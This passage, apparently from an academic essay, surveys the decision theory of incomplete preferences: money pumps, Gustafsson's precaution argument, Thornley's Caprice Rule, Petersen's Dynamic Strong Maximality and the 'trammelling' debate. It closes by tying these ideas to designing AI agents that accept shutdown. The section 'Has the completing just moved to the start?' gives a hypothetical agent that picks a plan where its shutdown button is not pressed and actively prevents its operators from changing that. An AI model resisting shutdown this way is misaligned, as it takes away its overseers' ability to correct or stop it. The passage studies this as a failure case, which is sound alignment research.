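- In the *single-sweetening* money pump, the agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A+.

In the souring pump, the agent loses if it makes both swaps. In the sweetening pump, it loses if it refuses the first swap, because it keeps A when it could have had A+. Both pumps are *non-forcing*, since the agent's preferences permit the loss but never require it. Gustafsson points out that the souring pump is also a poor way to make money, because the agent might stop at B, and the exploiter would then have traded B for A without receiving any payment.

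*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if no non-forcing pump works on it either. How an agent fares in the two small pumps depends on how it chooses when it faces a gap.

| What the agent does at a gap | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1/4 chance of ending with A− | 1/2 chance of keeping A |
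| Refuses any swap it does not strictly prefer | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| Plans ahead and keeps to its plan | Ends with A or B | Ends with A+ or B |

The second row describes John Wentworth's committee of subagents with vetoes.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

One kind of planner, the *naive* agent, picks from all the available plans one whose outcome it finds acceptable, then takes the first step without asking whether it will later change course. In the souring pump, the available plans lead to A, B and A−. Only A and B are maximal, so the agent might set out for B. Once it holds B, it can no longer get A, and it has no preference between B and A−. If it then chooses afresh, it may take A−.

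A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction, so it has to predict its own later choices. This is difficult when there is a gap, because the agent's preferences permit both keeping B and taking A−, and it can't tell which it would do.

A *resolute* agent picks a plan and carries it out, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. If it sets out for B in the souring pump, it stops at B. Edward McClennen introduced this approach in 1990, and people who work on AI alignment often discuss an informal version called "updatelessness".

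### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson thinks a rational agent with gaps would avoid the souring pump by keeping A. He then constructs another pump that exploits this caution.

To show that the agent should keep A, he considers what would be wrong with making both swaps:

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so the two swaps together are irrational.
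2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. When the agent makes it, only B and A− are available, and it prefers neither to the other.
4. So the first swap is irrational. It remains irrational even if the agent would in fact have stopped at B, because whether a choice is rational does not depend on what actually happens later.

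The agent should therefore never give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with a worse version of that option, unless the later choice might also give it something it prefers. In Gustafsson's *Precaution Money Pump*, following this advice works against the agent. The agent starts with A and may receive up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one. A−− is the accountant's job at $58,000, and B− is the clown's job with $1,000 less pay. The agent has no preference between the accountant's job and the clown's job at any of these salaries.

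| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | Keeps A |

At the fourth offer, the agent might choose A or B−. Refusing the third offer therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a cautious agent accepts B. This means that at the second offer it would effectively be choosing between A−− and B, and it might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks A−−, which is worse than A−, and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A−. A cautious agent therefore accepts A− at the first offer, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

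The third step of the argument for caution relies on what Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on what it has passed up. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, however unlikely. This assumption makes sense if rationality should not depend on luck. It is less helpful for predicting which preferences an AI system will have, since training can penalise only losses that actually occur.

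Gustafsson also makes a smaller assumption, that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made worse by some amount. He thinks the difficulty of comparing two options should affect both alike.

Much of the case for expected utility depends on this argument. Gustafsson uses completeness to argue for transitivity, continuity and the stronger versions of independence, though not for the weakest version. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. The transitivity argument works if preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate, so it matters whether apparent gaps in preferences are genuine or a kind of vagueness, as John Broome holds they are for betterness.

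### The Caprice Rule

Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, an agent that has turned down an option must never choose anything it strictly disprefers to that option. In the souring pump, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A. It strictly prefers A to A−, so it keeps B instead of swapping it for A−.

Avoiding a loss in the sweetening pump also requires foresight. At the first choice, the agent has not yet turned anything down, but it can see that two swaps would give it A+ and that keeping A would mean turning down A+. So it swaps A for B, and may then either swap B for A+ or keep B. The agent never has to act against a strict preference in either pump.

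The rule also works in the Precaution Money Pump. Only A and B are maximal among the agent's possible outcomes, so it refuses the first two offers. At the third, it may take B. If it refuses B, it cannot then take B−, because it prefers B to B−, so it keeps A. The agent knows it will follow the rule later, so it doesn't need to pay at the start to protect itself.

Other philosophers have also considered letting an agent's history guide its choices. In *Decisions, History, and Incommensurate Value*, Handfield says that prominent rules for choosing under uncertainty with incomplete preferences permit "manifestly irrational sequences of choice". He looks for an alternative and discusses strategies such as sticking with the status quo.

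### Strong Maximality and Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, is more general than Thornley's. It builds on a rule for single choices by the philosopher Richard Bradley. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) gives the example of a teacher who ranks three students from rough scores in maths and English. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and comparable at English, so the teacher ranks her higher. Bob is clearly better than Carol at English and clearly worse at maths, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann and Carol have overlapping scores in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked relative to each other.

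If the teacher has to pick one student, ordinary maximality permits Ann or Carol, because she ranks nobody above either of them. Bradley thinks a decision rule should permit only Ann, because Carol is exactly as good as Bob, and the teacher should not pick Bob when Ann is available. His rule, *Strong Maximality*, first eliminates every option that is strictly dispreferred to another. It then eliminates every option that is tied with an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until no more options can be eliminated.

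To state the rule formally, let S be the set of available options, and write x ≈ z if x and z are the same option or a chain of ties within S connects them. Then

x is strongly maximal in S if and only if there are no y and z in S such that x ≈ z and y ≻ z

If preferences are transitive, Strong Maximality permits the same options as ordinary maximality. Bradley also proves that, when there are finitely many options, Strong Maximality always permits at least one if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

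Petersen applies the rule to whole plans. Let Ω(n) be the set of plans available at a point n in a decision tree. Dynamic Strong Maximality permits a plan p at n if and only if

(a) p is strongly maximal in Ω(n), and
(b) no other such plan was previously more choiceworthy than p.

Suppose the agent in the souring pump has swapped A for B. Keeping B and taking A− both meet condition (a), as A is no longer available. But at the start, B was strongly maximal and A− was not, because the agent strictly preferred A to A−. Condition (b) therefore rules out A−.

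The rule is simpler for an agent that has transitive preferences, knows exactly what each plan leads to, and has followed the rule from the start, n₀. At any later point n, a plan p in Ω(n) is permitted if and only if

there is no q in Ω(n₀) such that q ≻ p

For such an agent, Dynamic Strong Maximality gives the same results as the Caprice Rule combined with foresight.

### Petersen's six propositions

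*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains six results about when agents avoid losses. The positive results hold both for agents with transitive preferences and for agents whose preferences are only Suzumura consistent.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopically, by Strong Maximality | Certainty | No forcing pump works |
| 2 | Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty | The agent permits a plan later exactly when it permitted it earlier |
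| 3 | Naively, by Dynamic Strong Maximality | Uncertainty, with three assumptions about plans | The same as Proposition 2 |
| 4 | By backward induction and Strong Maximality | Suzumura consistency | The agent may still miss a gain |
| 5 | By backward induction and Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | By backward induction and Dynamic Strong Maximality | Uncertainty, with two of the three assumptions | The same as Proposition 2 |

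Proposition 1 holds even for agents without foresight. An exploiter can force an agent from x₁ to xₙ only if the agent prefers each option to the one before. The agent loses overall only if it also prefers x₁ to xₙ. Together, these preferences form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. But a myopic agent may still lose in the two small pumps, which are non-forcing.

Proposition 2 holds for an agent with transitive preferences because the agent starts by picking an outcome that is maximal in the whole tree. That outcome remains available at each choice on the way to it. The agent strictly prefers nothing else in the tree to this outcome, so it neither passes up a better one nor finds one later. It can therefore reconsider its plan at every step without ending up with something worse than it could have had.

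### Choosing under uncertainty

Under uncertainty, a plan must specify what the agent will do for every outcome of each chance event. Petersen ranks plans with a set of functions, much as a set of utility functions can rank gambles. The framework could also represent unsettled probabilities, but the results assume that the agent assigns each event a single probability.

Proposition 3 makes three assumptions about plans:

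- *Material Planning* evaluates a plan by weighting what it leads to after each chance event by that event's probability.
- *Preference Stability* requires the agent's preferences between plans to stay the same as it moves through the tree.
- *Plan-Independent Probabilities* requires the probability of a chance event not to depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

To see why the third assumption matters, suppose an employer predicts people well and usually makes offers only to candidates who would accept $60,000 even if they could have $61,000. Before hearing from the employer, a candidate does best by planning to accept the lower salary. Once she can choose between the two, she strictly prefers the higher one, and if she is naive, she drops her plan.

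A sophisticated candidate foresees this and considers only plans that she would carry out. Proposition 6 does not need the third assumption because her later choices then agree with her earlier ones. Petersen's own example is *Sequential Transparent Newcomb*, a problem in which the probability of an event also depends on what the agent plans to do after it.

Consistency does not guarantee good results here, because the employer will usually turn down the sophisticated candidate. A resolute candidate is more likely to get an offer, but then has to accept less than she could have. All three candidates would face the same difficulty if their preferences were complete.

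Wentworth suspected that rules like Thornley's look good only in small decision trees, but Petersen's results put no limit on a tree's size. A planner can also match the coin-toss contract in the two-round pizza example. If it starts with mushroom, it accepts the first offer, then swaps anchovy for pepperoni if it can. If it starts with anchovy, it waits for the second offer and swaps only if both offers are pepperoni. Overall, it ends with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, the same odds as under the contract.

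Dynamic Strong Maximality rules out the committee's original policy because this plan is better than that policy according to both members' utility functions. In Caspar Hare's opaque sweetening case, the rule also requires choosing the sweetened option, and Francis and Gustafsson think rationality requires this too.

### Why backward induction fails without memory

Standard backward induction requires the agent to predict its own later choices, so it fails when two later options are tied or unranked. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed splitting the decision into versions that each assume a different later pick. The agent solves each version separately and chooses the solution it likes best.

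In the souring pump, one version assumes that the agent would keep B if it had it, so the agent may choose A or B. The other assumes that the agent would swap B for A−, so it chooses A. Neither version has A− as its solution, so an agent that sticks to the solution it picked won't end up with A−. But an agent that solves the problem again once it holds B may choose either B or A−.

Proposition 4 shows that splitting does not always work, even with Strong Maximality. Petersen's two reasons are that backward induction compares only the options at a particular point, and that Strong Maximality violates a condition called *Set Expansion*. This condition requires that if an agent permits two options in a small set, and still permits one of them when the set is enlarged, then it also still permits the other. In the souring pump, the agent permits both B and A− when those are its only options, but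 when A is available too, it permits B but not A−.

Bradley's example of the students shows that the problem can arise even if the agent keeps to its plan. Suppose the teacher can pick Ann now, or wait and then choose between Bob and Carol. If she assumes she would choose Bob, she picks Ann now. If she assumes she would choose Carol, she may pick Ann or wait for Carol, because she has not ranked them. Her solutions are therefore Ann and Carol, and she has no preference between them. Strong Maximality would have excluded Carol if the teacher had applied it to all three students together, but it does not exclude Carol here because neither solution includes Bob.

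An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality solves the problem by checking each plan against the options that were available earlier. Proposition 5 shows that, under certainty, such an agent always reaches a strongly maximal outcome if it also uses backward induction and splitting.

### Do past options matter?

Gustafsson objects that Thornley's rule gives an agent no reason for what it does at the second choice. In the souring pump, an agent that holds B can no longer have A, so Gustafsson regards the earlier chance to keep A as a sunk cost that should not affect the choice between B and A−. In his book, he classifies this kind of rule as the "Conservative Approach" to resolute choice and rejects it. Petersen's condition (b) faces the same objection.

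Thornley replies that his claim is about what capable artificial agents might do, whereas Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires. Even if rationality requires Decision-Tree Separability, it does not follow that capable agents will satisfy it. People often let their past choices influence them, and artificial agents may remember their past choices better than people do. Gustafsson answers that many people may be irrational.

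Thornley's position seems stronger as a claim about what AI systems will do. An agent with no preference between B and A− must still choose one somehow, and it can use its history to decide without giving up anything it prefers. Gustafsson is right that this does not make B better than A− at the time of choosing, but the agent can take B without preferring it.

Gustafsson also points out that an agent could avoid the same money pumps by completing its preferences, so the pumps alone do not favour the Caprice Rule. Thornley can accept this, because he only needs to show that an agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences.

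Both rules require memory. An agent that forgets both what it turned down and what it planned may take A− in the souring pump. Remembering its current plan is enough if it chose that plan well, so it does not need a record of every past option.

The agent also needs to know what choices it may face. In the sweetening pump, an agent that does not know it could swap B for A+ may keep A. But *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* observes that an agent that is indifferent between A and B may do the same.

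### Acting against a present preference

Resolute choice can protect any agent from losses, but Gustafsson objects that it can require her to choose against her preferences. Suppose the dean asks for the money first, and the academic with cyclic preferences resolves to refuse all his offers. She keeps A, but when he finally offers C, she has to turn it down although she prefers it to A. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the academic's preferences are supposed to include everything she cares about, including any value she places on keeping to a plan.

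She could instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants C. Gustafsson replies that her original preferences still seem irrational if she can escape the pump only by changing them. In such a case, he writes, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". The same reply would apply to an agent in the souring pump that planned to stop at B and came to prefer B to A−, since it would have filled a gap in its preferences.

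In the small money pumps, an agent that follows the Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality neither acts against its preferences nor has to complete them. If it stops at B, it has no preference for A− to act against, and it can still have no preference between B and A− afterwards. A resolute agent chooses against its preferences only in cases like the predictive employer, where sticking to a good plan later means passing up something better.

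### Would a complete agent be simpler?

Some readers of Petersen's work asked why anyone would build an agent with gaps in its preferences. One reader argued that if some complete ranking always fits what such an agent has done, designers might as well build an agent with that ranking. Another argued that an agent with a complete ranking would often be simpler, because it would not need a special rule for handling gaps.

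Petersen replies that a ranking that fits past choices may not predict new ones. Suppose an agent with gaps in its preferences chooses from A, B and A+, a slightly better version of A, and might take either A+ or B. An observer could predict this by treating A+ and B as tied and both as better than A. But if the agent then chooses from A+, B and B+, a slightly better version of B, this ranking implies that it will certainly take B+, when it might take A+.

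The same thing can happen within a single series of choices. Suppose an agent picks one of A and B+, then one of A+ and B, and keeps both picks. An agent with gaps might end up with B+ and B. If it were indifferent between A and B+, then by transitivity it would prefer A to B, and therefore A+ to B, so it would never take B at the second choice.

This reply shows that incomplete preferences can produce a pattern of choices that complete ones cannot. It gives designers a reason to build an agent with incomplete preferences only if they want that pattern, as they do for an agent that accepts shutdown. If they want only an agent that avoids losses, a utility function is enough and does not require the agent to remember its earlier options.

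Others defend gaps by arguing that ranking everything takes too much effort. An agent might need a long time to settle a hard comparison, and filling its gaps hastily might create a cycle and expose it to a forcing pump. Gustafsson answers that complete preferences require only a method for ranking any two options when the agent compares them, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing the answer to every sum. The method still has to be consistent, but an agent with a utility function already has a consistent method.

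## Whether repeated choice completes preferences in practice

An agent that plans ahead can avoid losses without filling its preferential gaps, but it may behave as though it had filled some of them. In the single-souring money pump, for example, an agent that has given up the accountant's job at $60,000 (A) for the clown's job (B) must then refuse the accountant's job at $59,000 (A−). It has no preference between B and A−, yet it acts as an agent with the preference B ≻ A− would.

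This refusal is the first point on which the two sides of the debate disagree. Sami Petersen holds that the agent still has the gap in its preferences and is using its history to choose. John Wentworth replies that, for getting an AI agent to accept shutdown, he cares about what the agent does.

### Two senses of trammelling

An agent might follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for avoiding losses, through many varied decisions and gradually come to behave like an agent that has complete preferences and always picks the best option. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this *trammelling*, a term Petersen coined. To trammel something is to restrict it.

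In Petersen's sense, trammelling happens only when repeated choice shrinks the set of options an agent permits itself. Wentworth and Elliott Thornley use the word more broadly, for any behaviour that looks as if the agent had completed its preferences. Wentworth also applies it to the pizza contract.

Refusing A− counts as trammelling in the broader sense but not in Petersen's. If the agent knew from the start that it could have A, B or A−, it permitted itself A and B and ruled out A−, because it strictly prefers A to A−. When it later refuses A−, it rules out nothing new, so there is no trammelling in Petersen's sense. There is trammelling in the broader sense because the agent reliably keeps B, even though its preferences between B and A− would allow either.

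The same thing happens when the later offer is an improvement. In the single-sweetening money pump, the agent has to swap A for B because it could then get the accountant's job at $61,000 (A+). One reader of Petersen's work objected that the agent reliably takes B over A although it has not ranked them. Petersen answered that his rule allows the agent to end with either A+ or B. Both are right, because the rule determines the agent's first step but not where it ends up.

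### When the agent knows what is coming

Petersen sorts the possible cases by what the agent knows about its future choices and by whether chance events occur along the way.

| What the agent knows | Choices only | Choices and chance events |
|---|---|---|
| It knows every choice it may face | No trammelling, by conceptual argument | No trammelling, by conceptual argument |
| It is unsure which choices it will face, but has considered them all | Petersen treats this as a known tree with chance events | Petersen treats this as a known tree with chance events |
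| It has overlooked some choices, but they lead to no new outcomes | No trammelling, by proof | Petersen leaves this for later work |
| It has overlooked some choices, and they lead to new outcomes | Limited trammelling, by proof | Petersen leaves this for later work |

Petersen and Eric Chen's argument for the top half of the table relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit or require and the choice the agent actually makes. If the preferences permit both A and B, they require neither, and choosing A does not change this.

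Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, takes A, and later faces the same two options. We can draw both choices as one decision tree in which every path leads to A or B. The rule therefore permits every path, so an agent that took A the first time may take B the second time.

Petersen's other example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Each is five metres away, in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, and a ranking that puts that one first will fit everything the mule does from then on. But the mule picked its direction arbitrarily, and Petersen thinks a designer who wanted an agent with preference gaps could ask for no more than that.

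Petersen argues that a new decision used to test the mule after it has arrived is just a continuation of the old decision tree. If the mule thought this continuation possible, its original plan already covered it, because a plan specifies what to do in every contingency.

Petersen's results about avoiding losses prove that an agent following the rule carries out only plans that it permitted at the start. The claim that therefore nothing that should be called trammelling has occurred is a conceptual argument, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* says that readers should evaluate it as one.

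### When unforeseen options appear

Appealing to the original plan doesn't work if the agent is later offered an option it never considered. Suppose it knows only about A and B and takes B. Someone then offers to swap B for A−. The agent has faced two separate problems, A against B and B against A−, and its preferences permit either choice in each. To avoid ending with something worse than A, it must refuse A−. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling.

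He extends his rule to cover surprises. For an agent with transitive preferences, the extended rule permits an option if the agent does not strictly prefer any other option that is available now or that it earlier knew it could have had. The rule ignores surprises on paths the agent did not take, because the agent can no longer reach them.

Proposition 7 covers surprises that bring further choices but no new outcomes. If the agent was free to choose between two outcomes at the start, it is still free to choose between them whenever both are available. This is because an outcome the agent permitted was not worse than anything in the original list, so it cannot be worse than anything in a later list that contains nothing new.

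New outcomes can take this freedom away. Suppose an accountant's job can pay up to $62,000 and a clown's job up to $42,000. The agent prefers a higher salary within each career but has not ranked jobs across careers. At first it knows of only two jobs, the accountant's at $60,000 and the clown's at $40,000, and it takes the clown's. The table shows a series of offers, each of which the agent did not expect.

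| Offer | What the rule permits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant at $59,000 | Refusing | The agent has passed up $60,000 |
| Accountant at $61,000 | Accepting or refusing | The agent has not passed up a better accounting job |
| Accountant at $60,000, after refusing $61,000 | Refusing | The agent has passed up $61,000 |
| Clown at $42,000 | Accepting | The agent prefers this to its current job |
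| Accountant at $62,000 | Accepting or refusing | No accounting job pays more |

The offer of $60,000 is an example of trammelling in Petersen's own sense. At the start, the agent was free to choose that job over the clown's job at $40,000. When it faces the same two jobs again, it is no longer free to do so, because it refused an offer in between.

Proposition 8 describes when such a loss of freedom cannot happen. If the agent has not ranked any of the available options against the others, and strictly prefers no option at all to any of them, it can choose freely among them regardless of what surprises it has met. The top salaries in the two careers meet this condition. The accountant's job at $61,000 does not, so the agent is free to take it only until it passes up $62,000.

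Proposition 9 gives a minimum number of options that are always safe in this way. It assumes that the options divide into groups, such that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two in different groups. Petersen calls these groups *comparability classes*. The example has two, one for each career. The agent is always free to choose among the best options of the different groups, so at least as many options stay open as there are groups.

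The rule never forbids the best job in a group. If it forbade the best accounting job while that job was available, the agent would have to strictly prefer another option to it, one that is available now or that the agent knew it could have had before. Because the agent can compare that option with an accounting job, the option must also be in the accounting group. But the agent strictly prefers nothing in that group to the best job in it, so the rule cannot forbid that job. A corollary is that when n of these best options are available together, the agent can choose freely among at least n options.

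Petersen describes this as an upper bound on how complete the agent's preferences can become. It is easier to understand as a lower bound on how many gaps survive, and that bound can be low. If there are two careers with ten salaries each, the agent has a gap in all hundred pairs that combine a job from one career with a job from the other. The result guarantees that the agent stays free to choose in only one of these pairs, the one with the two top salaries. An agent that has passed up the best accounting job will refuse every worse accounting job from then on.

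Petersen replies that only the top outcomes matter. In his example, each outcome is labelled with a pair of numbers. The agent can compare two outcomes only if their first numbers match, and it then prefers the one with the larger second number. The agent finds the best outcome for each first number, and it can always choose freely among these. This is reassuring if the agent can usually reach those best outcomes, but less so if it has to choose among mediocre ones after passing up good ones.

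### Where the bound stops applying

The results about new outcomes depend on transitivity. Suppose an agent has the strict preferences A ≻ C and C ≻ B but has never ranked A against B. It chooses B over A, and then C becomes available. The extended rule forbids keeping B, because the agent prefers C to B, and also forbids taking C, because the agent prefers A to C and passed up A. If the agent's preferences were transitive, it would have preferred A to B and would not have taken B.

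The assumption that options divide into groups is more demanding. An accountant's job at $300,000 would probably be preferable to the clown's job at $40,000. The agent could then compare the $300,000 job with both the clown's job and the accountant's job at $60,000, but could not compare the latter two with each other, so the options cannot be divided into groups. People's gaps usually seem to close like this when one option improves enough, so Proposition 9 applies to few people. The assumption suits Thornley's proposal better, because the agent there has a gap between any two courses of events that end in shutdown at different times, however good one of them is. If the agent can also compare any two that end at the same time, its options divide into groups by shutdown time.

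Even then, the groups exist only for sure outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides between A, the accountant's job, which scores 60 for pay and 20 for enjoyment, and B, the clown's job, which scores 40 and 50. The toss averages 50 for pay and 35 for enjoyment. Raising the accountant's pay by one point improves the averages to 50.5 and 35, while making the clown's job one point more enjoyable improves them to 50 and 35.5. An agent with these two utility functions strictly prefers each improved toss to the original but has not ranked the improved tosses against each other, so comparability does not divide gambles into groups.

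The results also need each group to have a best option. If a salary could always be higher, then for any job, the agent might pass up a better one, so no job would be permanently safe.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* acknowledges two omissions: cases that combine surprises with chance events, and a full account of how to choose when some possibilities are unforeseen. Petersen expects the first to make little difference to his conclusions, and he points out that nobody has given a satisfactory account of the second, even for agents with complete preferences. He also suggests that readers who reject his conceptual argument about known trees can apply the proofs to those trees instead, because any option that stays open under surprise also stays open when the agent knows what is coming. Those readers would then have only the limited guarantee for the best options in each group.

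### Has the completing just moved to the start?

Wentworth objects that Petersen has defined the problem away. On Wentworth's reading, the agent somehow picks one of the permitted plans when it is switched on and then behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan, so all the trammelling happens at the first moment. Wentworth doesn't think it helps that nobody knows in advance which plan the agent will pick. If an agent's preferences gradually became complete, he argues, we would not deny it just because we could not have predicted the final ranking.

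He illustrates the objection with an agent that permits itself either of two plans, one on which its shutdown button gets pressed and one on which it does not. The agent picks one and carries it out, actively preventing its operators from changing the result. The gap it had at the start has not helped its operators.

Petersen agrees that such an agent would be a failure, and that permitting several plans is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown. He thinks Thornley's proposal deals with this by adding requirements on how the agent chooses. But he denies that picking a plan amounts to completing preferences. Suppose an agent takes B from the options A+, A and B. If this revealed the preference B ≻ A+, the agent would take B whenever it faced the same options again, whereas an agent with a gap between B and A+ might take A+ next time. Choosing a whole plan at the outset is also a single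 choice of this kind, and it doesn't change which plans the agent permits itself.

Petersen and Wentworth disagree partly about which comparison to make. Petersen asks what the agent might have done if it had started again, and Wentworth asks what it will do for the rest of this run. If a developer switched on a thousand copies of the agent, the variety in their plans would be evidence of a gap in its preferences. Someone dealing with one copy that had already picked its plan would only see it pursuing that plan with determination.

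*Constructive Decision Theory* distinguishes theories meant to describe tastes from theories meant to characterise consistent choice. It argues that a theory of tastes should allow for indecision, since we recognise it in ourselves and others. The same distinction fits the positions of Petersen and Wentworth. Petersen's results are about an agent's tastes and which choices those tastes leave open, while Wentworth wants to know whether the agent will choose as if its preferences were complete.

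### What an agent's choices reveal

Wentworth came to think that he and Petersen had been discussing different sets of preferences: those that go into the agent's decision rule, and the agent's revealed preferences, which an observer infers from its behaviour. The two sets may differ. Wentworth wants to know whether the revealed preferences of an agent that follows Petersen's rule will stay incomplete.

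Petersen replied that choices reveal less about preferences than people often suppose. An agent that takes A when B is available may prefer A, be indifferent or have a preferential gap between the two. The problem is worse under uncertainty, because a choice between gambles also depends on the agent's beliefs, and an observer who sees only the choice can't separate beliefs from preferences. Economists get round this by assuming, for example, that the agent's beliefs match the objective chances. Petersen thinks that we care about preferences because they help us predict behaviour, and a ranking inferred from one choice may predict the next one wrongly.

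Wentworth accepts that a few choices reveal little, but he has in mind a more demanding test, in which an observer offers the agent many chances to pay for a change. Suppose the agent pays to move from A to A+, but never pays to move between A and B or between A+ and B, in either direction. Any ranking that fits this behaviour must have a gap, for the same reason as in the test that separates gaps from indifference, except that here payments replace stated preferences.

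Repeated choices can also be evidence of incomplete preferences when no payments are involved. Cailloux and Destercke count only stable preferences as preferences, so on their definition an agent that takes A+ one day and B the next from the same list has incomplete preferences. Its choices could also be modelled as a complete ranking with occasional random errors, but Cailloux and Destercke reply that people's choices change systematically with how the options are presented, which random error cannot fully explain. The evidence would be different for an artificial agent that picks at random between options it does not rank. It would always take A+ over A but vary between each of them and B, so the random errors would have to affect some pairs and never others.

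How much an observer can learn from an agent's choices also depends on how the agent breaks ties. Thornley separates the decision rule, which may permit several options, from a further rule that picks one of them. An agent could pick at random, or it could keep what it already has if that is permitted. The two agents have the same preferences and the same permitted options, but only the one picking at random will show the gap in its preferences by varying its choices.

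*Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, by Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro (2025), studies how to test whether someone's choices fit an incomplete ranking when the observer cannot control which options are offered. The test becomes computationally hard once the ranking need not be complete. So it may be difficult to confirm from an agent's ordinary behaviour that its preferences are still incomplete.

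### One completion for each problem

Thornley, whose proposal depends on gaps in the agent's preferences, concedes more to Wentworth than Petersen does. An agent that avoids dominated results must end with a maximal option. Thornley points out that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having complete preferences: it is indifferent among the maximal options and strictly prefers them to everything else. If the agent could have had A, B or A−, the ranking A ~ B ≻ A− fits whether it ends with A or B.

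This ranking is a preserving completion, since it keeps A ≻ A−. Lahiri's layered construction gives such a completion for any finite list of sure outcomes.

Thornley's concession is compatible with Petersen's claim that no complete ranking represents the agent, because the completion that fits what the agent permits itself changes with the problem. When the options are A, B and A−, the completion ties A with B. When they are A+, A and B, it ties A+ with B and ranks A below both. No single ranking can contain both ties, because it would then have to tie A+ with A, and the agent strictly prefers A+.

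How much this point matters depends on how an agent's life divides into decision problems. If the agent faces many separate problems and disregards earlier choices when it starts each one, its choices across them can show a gap that no complete ranking would produce. If it treats its whole existence as one long problem and remembers every option it has passed up, a single completion is enough to fit its choices. Petersen's reply that fresh decisions merely continue the old tree favours the second view.

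Thornley denies that designers start with an agent whose revealed preferences are complete. He assumes that they can create an agent that will pay to move from A− to A but not between B and either of them. The payment test then reveals a gap, at least until the agent meets a money pump. Afterwards, the agent reliably chooses B over A−. Thornley calls this a *functional* completing of its preferences because he thinks it is an open question whether the other marks of preference will accompany it. The agent might always keep B when offered A− but never spend anything to make B more likely than A−.

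### Whether the agent would pay

Much of the dispute so far is about terminology. Petersen and his critics agree that an agent following his rule refuses A− after passing up A, that it may still end with A or B, and that a complete ranking fits its behaviour in that problem. They disagree about whether to call this behaviour trammelling. They also disagree about what the agent would pay for, which affects how it behaves.

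Petersen argues that an agent with several permitted options doesn't mind moving probability from one to another, because it counts none of them as better. He compares it to an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent among its best options, so that every way of spreading probability over them has the same expected utility. The comparison holds as long as moving probability is free. An agent that is indifferent between A and B will never pay to swap A for B, since B minus the fee is worse than A. But if the agent has a gap between A and B, B minus a small fee is still unranked against A, so Dynamic Strong Maximality permits it to pay or refuse. If it pays, the rule forbids it from paying again to get A back, because it would then hold A minus two fees.

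Under uncertainty, the rule can even require the agent to accept a utility penalty. Wentworth asked Petersen to work through a case in which chances to swap A for B and B for A+ come up at random. The two-round pizza example is such a case, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+. Suppose every swap between anchovy and another topping now carries a penalty of 0.1 units of utility on both David's scale and John's, while swaps between mushroom and pepperoni still carry none.

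Under the plan that matched the coin-toss contract, the agent has a 1/4 chance of starting with mushroom and paying to swap it for anchovy, and a 1/8 chance of doing this and then also paying to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. It has another 1/8 chance of starting with anchovy, receiving two offers of pepperoni and paying to swap. The expected number of paid swaps is therefore 0.5, which costs 0.05 on each scale.

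| Plan | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never swap anchovy for another topping, or another topping for anchovy | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Swap as above and pay each time | 2.45 | 1.95 |

The paying plan scores higher on both utility functions, so an agent with those functions strictly prefers it. No other plan that leaves anchovy alone does better than the one in the table, because the best any of them can do is swap mushroom for pepperoni. Dynamic Strong Maximality therefore forbids every plan on which the agent never pays to cross its preferential gaps.

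This supports the reader who told Petersen that his agent cannot improve on its choices because it already makes the trades that a committee of subagents would negotiate. It also shows that a gap in the rule's input preferences does not guarantee the pattern of refusals used in Wentworth's payment test. Petersen can still say that both anchovy and pepperoni remain possible results, and that his rule does not make the agent prefer either. But that would not satisfy an operator who wanted the agent to leave the choice of topping alone.

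The result depends on the agent ranking gambles by their expected utility under each utility function. An agent could also satisfy principles that forbid particular payments, and Petersen has always presented his rule as one part of a larger design. Thornley relies on a further principle, Timestep Dominance, to stop an agent from paying to change when it shuts down.

*Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, continues Petersen's work on how much freedom an agent has to give up to choose consistently over time. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, incomplete preferences and consistent choice over time may conflict even in mundane problems where preferences never change. The paper characterises the most permissive choice rule of its kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

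## Why accepting shutdown seems to require preferential gaps

An agent does little harm by acting as though it had ranked the clown's job against the accountant's. Such behavior matters more if designers rely on the agent's preferential gaps for safety, for example to keep it from interfering with its own shutdown.

### The shutdown problem

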